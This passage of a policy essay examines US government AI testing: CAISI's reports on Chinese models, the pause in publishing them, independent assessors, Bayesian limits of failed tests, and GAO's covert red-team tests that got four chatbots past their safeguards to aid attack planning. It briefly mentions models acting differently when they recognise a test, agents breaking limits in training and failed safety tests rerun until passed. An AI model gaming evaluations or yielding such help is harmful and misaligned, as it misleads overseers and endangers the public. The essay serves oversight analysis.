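He says CAISI gave no method for its claim that DeepSeek's models cost more per token, but the actual claim was about the cost of reaching similar performance. That cost can be higher even when each token is cheaper, if the model uses more tokens. His point about political bias is stronger. CAISI looked for Chinese party narratives but not for American equivalents, so its test can't show that American models are neutral, though it can support a finding about DeepSeek.

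The report's framing is harder to defend than its measurements. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) reports that it described Chinese models as "adversary AI". Lutnick said the report showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", but tests of three models from one company can't support a conclusion about foreign AI in general. CAISI's researchers were more careful and warned that the findings were preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

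Hartford could make these arguments because CAISI had published the names of the models, the kinds of test and the results. Other people could use the same material to find the mistakes in his arguments. If CAISI had classified the report, the public would have had only Lutnick's summary.

### Later reports on Chinese models

CAISI answered some of the objections in its later reports. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and stated that it had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

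In DeepSeek's results, V4 performed about as well as American models released two months earlier, while in CAISI's it performed as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On GPQA-Diamond, V4 scored 90 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites programs in another language, V4 scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. DeepSeek may have trained V4 on material similar to the public tests, or PortBench may measure a skill that V4 lacks. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because they can't see PortBench's tasks.

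Some findings favoured the Chinese companies. V4 cost less than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. Public hijacking attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2, although the model helped with every cyberattack task in one test of its safeguards. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI's staff were evidently willing to report results that didn't suit the secretary's message.

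The report on Kimi K2 Thinking shows that a detail of the method can greatly change the result. The model's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points when the questions were in Chinese, but only 7 per cent when they were in English. A reader who saw one figure without the language could be misled.

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, published on 23 July 2026, is the most useful for officials who want to compare testers. K3 completed The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network, in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The two institutes called the results preliminary and gave K3's overall cyber score a wider uncertainty interval than other models' scores because it came from a single benchmark.

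### The halt in publication

In June 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments of models while the government put the new executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models internally. White House officials had also told it to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

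The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still came out after the halt. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but gives the developer's market value on 17 July, so it must have come out after its stated date. No assessment seems to have followed these two. In late November, the CAISI page on NIST's website still featured GLM-5.2 under news.

Both exceptions are Chinese models. The reports include American models' scores for comparison but cover those models' weaknesses in less detail. If a government publishes only its tests of foreign rivals, the public record will be one-sided even if every report is accurate.

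CAISI's leadership also changed repeatedly. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported on 8 November that CAISI still had no permanent director and that the head of NIST was filling in.

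In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. They would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed officials.

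The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer's figure of about $15 million includes a loan, which probably explains the difference. With either budget, CAISI has little money for the repeat tests and transcript reviews that would let it check its own work.

As of early December, no one appears to have announced a new permanent director or a return to regular publication. But Congress may soon ask more questions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and plan oversight of how AI companies disclose safety incidents. House members from both parties have also launched a caucus to assess the causes of AI failures and inform Congress's response.

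### Secrecy and closeness to the White House

The best argument for secrecy is that a published test can help attackers. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticises the order but accepts that a secret benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A report on an unreleased model could also tell criminals what to try before the developer has fixed the problem.

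The Pentagon has used a broader version of this argument about weapons. It has an independent office that tests new weapons and must by law publish its annual reports. In 2026 the office put the reports behind a login that only people with a Defense Department card can use. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official justified the change by saying that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into a detailed profile of American weaknesses. The worry is reasonable, because reports that are harmless individually may reveal more when read together.

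Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross replied that public reports help to get dangerous faults fixed before they hurt service members. The reports also help Congress decide which weapons to fund. The office had already lost about 74 per cent of its staff and nearly 80 per cent of its budget, which makes the Pentagon's argument harder to accept. The Pentagon may have a real security concern or may be trying to avoid criticism, and outsiders have no good way to tell which without seeing the reports.

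There are also good reasons to bring testers closer to the White House. CAISI's findings seem to have had little influence on the decision to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and a tester closer to the decision-makers might get more attention and money. A White House official told The Information that the October plan was a response to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. UK AISI still publishes results despite being close to political power. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, according to Transformer.

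Critics of the American arrangement told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. No evidence of this has become public. But staff who have seen one director removed within days may hesitate to report something unwelcome, and without published reports, outsiders could not tell whether staff had softened a finding. Publishing reports or keeping the tester independent of the White House would each reduce this risk even without the other, but in 2026 CAISI was losing both safeguards.

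Hickok adds that the executive order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress. It also gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, and provides no way to get the criteria or results through a freedom of information request.

### Other people who could check

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors of the government's tests. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses, work mainly for the agencies that sponsor them. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with AI and cyber security. The assessors would examine the evidence, but cleared federal officials would make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving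 cloud services.

The main advantage is that developers don't pay the centres, whose contracts restrict outside work. But the Defense Department does pay them, and the NSA belongs to that department. A centre could therefore be independent of OpenAI and still reluctant to embarrass its sponsor. The Federation accepts that the extra step would take time and money. If an assessor took ten of the 30 days the executive order allows, the testers would have only 20. It would be better for the centres to check the benchmark and the threshold beforehand, then review a sample of results after release.

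Private auditors could examine companies under state law. Companies usually pay for their own audits, which gives an auditor who wants to keep a client a reason to be lenient. A law can reduce this problem by setting standards for auditors, requiring them to publish a summary, and preventing companies from dismissing them over an unwelcome finding or cancelling the audit.

States' freedom to set their own AI rules depends on Congress. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state AI laws that are less strict than the bill. The new version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

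An evaluator embedded in a company could catch problems that a pre-release test would miss, such as an agent that breaks its limits during training or a failed safety test that the company reruns until the model passes. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluation firms, but the Associated Press points out that the AI companies can limit the evaluators' access or end the work. An embedded evaluator would be a much stronger check with a fixed term, a guaranteed list of records and the right to report to a regulator without the company's permission.

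| Who checks | Who pays | Who can withdraw access |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | The federal government | The developer, because the agreements are voluntary |
| Federally funded research centre | The Defense Department | The department, or the developer while testing remains voluntary |
| Auditor required by law | Usually the developer | Neither, if the law guarantees access |
| Embedded evaluator | The developer or an outside funder | The developer, unless a contract or law prevents it |

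Private checks also leave the government's role unclear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what government testing is for if the largest companies set up their own evaluation teams or hire outsiders. One answer is that judging some threats requires secret intelligence that private firms lack. Another is that a government doesn't depend on companies for future business. But a private auditor can't easily check a classified government test, so private checks would do more to check developers than to check the NSA.

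### What a classified evaluation could still publish

Officials can keep test questions secret and still explain how they ran the test. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report describes a private benchmark of 30 malicious cyber requests. It prints none of the requests, but it lists the kinds of attack they covered and explains that CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks on each model. These details let readers judge how much the result is worth. For instance, a model that refused all 30 requests might still comply with up to about 10 per cent of similar ones.

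A classified evaluation could publish the same kind of information:

- the exact version of the model, the dates of the test and how long the testers had access
- whether safeguards were on, and how many tokens the model could use
- the broad subject, the number of tasks and attempts, and the uncertainty in the result
- whether people read the transcripts, and how often they found cheating or a faulty task
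- who set the threshold, who applied it and whether a second team reached the same verdict

Most of this would be of little use to an attacker. If a test covers a very narrow subject, the number of tasks could occasionally reveal something, so officials could give a range instead.

Outsiders would also want to know that nobody changed the test after seeing the score. Before the test, the agency could put the questions, marking rules and threshold in a file, add random characters so that nobody can guess the contents, and publish a hash of the file. An inspector with security clearance, perhaps from the Government Accountability Office, could later recalculate the hash. If it matched, the inspector could tell the public, without revealing the file's contents, that the agency had used the original rules.

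The result itself is more sensitive. If the NSA announced that an unreleased model could break into a certain kind of network, criminals would know the model was worth stealing. Officials could give Congress the result immediately and publish it once the developer or the network's owners had fixed the weakness. They could also release old test questions once models had become too strong for the questions to be useful. Outside experts could then check the marking for mistakes, and the agency could correct them before writing its next test.

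## What can a pass or a failure prove?

Even a result that other people have checked can mislead if readers draw the wrong conclusion from it. Some of the confusion comes from the word "pass", which means different things in different tests. A pass on a test of hacking skill is bad news for a security agency because it shows that the model can break into a network, but a pass on a safeguard test is good news because testers tried to get harmful help and failed.

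A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can do so with the tools, budget and settings of that test, even if its next nine attempts fail. Failing every attempt does not prove that a model lacks the ability, because the tester may have stopped before finding a way to draw it out.

Tests of safeguards have the same imbalance: one breach proves a weakness, while a week without one proves much less.

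### How much doubt a failed test leaves

The numbers in this example are invented. Before a test, officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model can take over a well-defended network. If the model has this ability, the test will detect it 70 per cent of the time. The test never gives a false positive.

Of 1,000 models in this position, 200 would have the ability. The test would reveal it in 140 of them and miss it in 60. The 800 models without the ability would also fail, so 60 of the 860 models that fail, or 7 per cent, would be dangerous. A test that reveals the ability 95 per cent of the time would miss it in only 10 of the 200, leaving 10 dangerous models among 810 failures, or about 1 per cent.

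This is an application of Bayes' theorem. If p is the chance of the ability before the test and s is the chance that the test reveals an ability that exists, then

chance of the ability after a failed test = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

| Chance before the test | After failing a test with s = 70% | After failing a test with s = 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 7.0% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 31.0% | 7.0% |

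Officials have to estimate p from other evidence, such as what the developer's previous model could do and how fast scores have been rising. As models improve, p rises, and officials should be less reassured when a model fails the same test. A test that was good enough for last year's models may therefore be too weak for this year's, even if nobody has found a fault in it.

Evaluators can estimate s, the chance that their procedure brings out an ability the model has, by trying it on models known to have that ability. If the usual prompts, tools and budget bring it out in 14 of 20 trials, the estimate is 70 per cent, but with so few trials s could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 85 per cent. The estimate may also be too high for a new model that needs different prompts or behaves differently when it recognises a test.

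A second test helps if it can catch what the first one missed. Suppose two independent tests each reveal the ability 70 per cent of the time. If neither finds it, the chance that the model has it falls from 7 per cent after the first test to about 2 per cent after the second. But if both tests use software that lacks the same essential tool, they will miss the same models, and the chance will stay close to 7 per cent.

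Successes can also mislead, because an agent may cheat or a grader may make a mistake. Suppose that 5 per cent of the models without the ability appear to succeed for these reasons. Among the 1,000 models, the first test would then produce 140 real successes and 40 false ones, so a model that succeeded would have a 78 per cent chance of having the ability. If officials had initially put the chance of the ability at 2 per cent, a success would raise it to only 22 per cent.

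Testers can usually settle doubts about a pass by reading the transcript and repeating the attack. Failures are harder to check. A transcript may show that a tool crashed or the model refused, but it can't show that the model would have failed with every other set-up.

### How costs set the threshold

Officials still have to decide whether a 7 per cent chance is low enough. If M is the cost of releasing a dangerous model and F is the cost of restricting a harmless one, restriction has the lower expected cost when

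p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

where p is now the chance of the ability after the test. If missing a danger would cost ten times as much as a false alarm, officials should restrict the model when p is above 9 per cent. Starting from 20 per cent, a failure on either of the two tests would then be enough to allow release. If missing a danger would cost 50 times as much, the threshold falls to about 2 per cent. Failing the better test would still be enough, but failing the weaker one would not.

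At that higher cost, the weaker test can't affect the decision, because officials would restrict the model whether it succeeded or failed. The test would be worth running for this decision only if it revealed the ability at least 92 per cent of the time. An agency can do this calculation before it pays for a test.

Nobody knows M or F precisely, and the formula assumes that a restriction removes the whole danger. But two officials who disagree about a release can use the formula to find out whether they disagree about the evidence or about the values of M and F. It also explains why different actions need different thresholds. A two-week delay does less harm than a ban, so a smaller chance of danger justifies it. Releasing a model's weights can't be undone, which raises M and lowers the threshold for restricting the release.

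### GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

Senator Maggie Hassan asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, how people could misuse commercial AI tools. In spring 2026, GAO secretly tested the safeguards of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, dated 16 October and made public on 18 November, says that all four products supplied information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack.

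GAO chose the four platforms using survey and web traffic data, according to MeriTalk (2026). It randomly assigned two to a scenario about an attack meant to kill many people and the other two to one about economic damage from an attack on the electricity grid. All four reacted with safeguards such as refusals, deleted answers or suspended accounts. The investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours of testing.

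After getting four AI chatbots to help plan terror attacks, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) checked their information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that GAO called the plans "largely viable" but found mistakes, including inaccurate maps. GAO changed some of its checks for safety and didn't try every instruction. It was judging whether the information could help with planning, not whether an attack would succeed.

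The companies didn't know about the tests, so they couldn't prepare or give the investigators a more cautious version. GAO had long used the same approach on government agencies. *Investigative Operations*, from 2007, describes how investigators with counterfeit documents carried radioactive material across the northern and southern US borders. It calls the results of such operations "irrefutable evidence" of how agencies perform under live conditions. The crossings proved that a smuggler could get through, but they couldn't show what share of smugglers the border guards were stopping.

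### What four tests can't show

The chatbot tests prove that a determined person could get this kind of information from each product as it was in spring 2026, but they don't show how often such a person would succeed. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests described one point in time, were too few for statistical significance and gave no basis for comparing the platforms.

Each platform had one test, and the platforms didn't all face the same scenario. To rank two chatbots, investigators would have to put both through the same scenario many times. Suppose one chatbot gives way in half of all sessions and another in 80 per cent. Investigators would need about 40 sessions with each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At up to 12 hours a session, testing both could take almost 1,000 hours.

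A rate also depends on what the tester counts. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company sorted more than 300 of GAO's prompts by the answers they received. Kevin Walsh of GAO said about a third of the answers were benign, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something less harmful. OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and identified three that fell short of its policies. If all three were among the 325, fewer than 1 per cent of those responses broke its policies by OpenAI's count, even though GAO got what it wanted from every platform.

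These figures are compatible because an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic told GAO that it layers its safeguards because it assumes any single one can fail. Suppose a product has three layers and each independently stops 80 per cent of harmful requests. Then 0.8 per cent of those requests get past all three (0.2^3). But someone who sends 300 requests, each with that chance of success, has about a 91 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The share of bad responses may help a company track its own progress, but a security agency should care more about the share of determined users who eventually succeed and how long they take.

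Some safeguards act too late to stop the user from getting an answer. One company suspended an investigator's account after testing had ended. A late suspension can still make a second attempt harder. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

A larger investigation came closer to measuring frequency. CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran hundreds of tests on ten chatbots while posing as teenagers planning violence. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026) reports that eight of the ten gave practical help. That count doesn't distinguish a chatbot that helped once from one that helped every time. Even a rate for each chatbot would apply only to prompts like those the investigators used.

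GAO's tests don't measure uplift either. Anthropic objected that nobody had attempted the same task without AI. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope. Yet according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026), GAO's report states that the chatbots helped complete in hours plans that "could have taken weeks or months". This may be true, but it is the investigators' judgement, not a test result. They also used outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together, and OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where the details came from.

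Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, said that unless Congress acts, a major AI-assisted attack is a question of "when – not if". Four tests can't support that forecast, which also depends on how many people would try such an attack and whether they could carry it out. The tests do support her narrower point that the safeguards needed work. A company doesn't need to know how often a safeguard fails before it repairs a demonstrated weakness.

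### Rules for acting on results

Appendix 3 of the EU Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter sets out three conditions for evidence: internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The Code doesn't govern GAO's work, but the covert tests show how an evaluation can meet one of these conditions better than another.

GAO's finding that the safeguards failed has strong internal validity because the investigators received the answers. The finding that a chatbot produced a viable plan is weaker because people helped assemble the plan.

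GAO's test had strong external validity because it used the same products as the public. But experienced investigators may get further than ordinary users. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, also said that GAO had used paid American accounts, which the company treats as less risky than free or foreign ones. A test with free accounts might have faced stricter safeguards.

Reproducibility was the weakest of the three. GAO withheld its prompts because publishing them could help attackers. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes Anthropic asking for more detail "so that we can reproduce the results". GAO could give each company the transcripts from its own model in confidence, so the company could repeat the test without the prompts becoming public.

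The three conditions help a regulator decide whether to trust a result, but they don't settle how much doubt is acceptable after a model fails a test. That depends on who has the burden of proof. If a regulator restricts only models that have demonstrated a dangerous ability, a developer that runs weak tests will find less and face fewer restrictions. If the developer has to show that the ability is absent, it has a reason to run good tests, because weak ones leave too much doubt. But harmless models will then face restrictions whenever nobody has a good enough test.

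In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing GPT-6 Astra and could not rule out that the model had reached the company's Critical threshold, Reuters reported on 7 August. Because of this doubt, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber security, and two days later it began a limited launch.

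"Critical" is a finding that the model has the ability, whereas OpenAI could say "cannot rule out" because its evidence was incomplete, much as officials in the invented example can't dismiss a 7 per cent chance. Acting on "cannot rule out" also made sense, since a pause in some internal work is easy to reverse and the theft or escape of a model may not be. But a developer that can't rule out danger in any new model will eventually use the phrase for all of them, and officials will no longer be able to tell from it which models are more worrying. The phrase would be more useful if the developer also published what test result would settle the question and when it will test next.

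OpenAI launched Astra despite its Critical classification. Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Once a developer accepts that a model is dangerous without safeguards, the case for releasing it depends on the safeguards. The evidence that they work is mostly that testers have failed to break them, which is weaker than the evidence that the model has dangerous capabilities.

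### When a result expires

GAO tested the chatbots in spring, but the public didn't see the results until November. By then, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. An OpenAI spokesperson said the tests had used an older version of ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok* (2026). The other companies also told GAO that their products had improved. Those improvements could have closed the gaps GAO found, so the results are weak evidence about the safeguards in use by November.

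OpenAI's evidence of improvement is weak too. The company sent GAO's old requests to GPT-6 Astra, which refused the ones that had led to the three unacceptable responses. GAO's report contains no independent verification of this. Replaying old prompts also leaves out the most important part of the original test, in which investigators could change their approach after each refusal. A model that refuses every old prompt can still comply with a new one. A fair retest would give investigators the same 12 hours with the new model and let them adapt. It should also examine any harmful responses they obtain, because a more capable model might give more useful help once its safeguards fail.

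How quickly a result goes out of date depends on what the tester found.

| Finding | What it shows | What can make it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| The model did the dangerous task | That version has the ability under the test conditions | Very little, unless the developer changes the model |
| The model failed the task | This test did not bring out the ability | Better prompts, new tools, larger budgets or further training |
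| A tester got past the safeguards | The safeguards had a weakness | A repair, which needs its own test |
| No tester got past the safeguards | The methods tried did not work | New methods, or changes to the model or its filters |

A failed test of ability can become out of date even if the model stays the same. If the price of computing falls by four-fifths, an attacker who could once afford 10 million tokens can afford 50 million, enough to change results on some cyber tests. Connecting the model to a new tool can have a similar effect. A test report should therefore state the model version and budget it covers, and which changes would require a new test.

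Agencies also need a date for testing the next generation of models, in case nobody tells them about a change. If progress follows a steady doubling time d, a developer's models will go from their current time horizon H to a threshold T in

months to threshold = d × log₂(T / H)

Suppose the threshold is a 16-hour task and the best current model can reliably complete 4-hour tasks. A new model would reach the threshold after two doublings, or about nine months at the rate of 4.7 months per doubling that UK AISI estimated for cyber tasks in February 2026. An agency should test well before then, because the trend may speed up and the estimate of the current horizon may be too low.

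Full tests are expensive to repeat, and the International Network says it is still unsettled whether versions that use less computing count as good practice. The answer probably depends on the result. Suppose a reduced test reveals a dangerous ability only 30 per cent of the time when a model has it. A failure then lowers the chance that the model has the ability from 20 per cent to 15 per cent, which is little reason to lift a restriction. But a genuine success on the reduced test is as conclusive as one on the full test. An agency could run the reduced version after every update and save the full one for models it is considering clearing.
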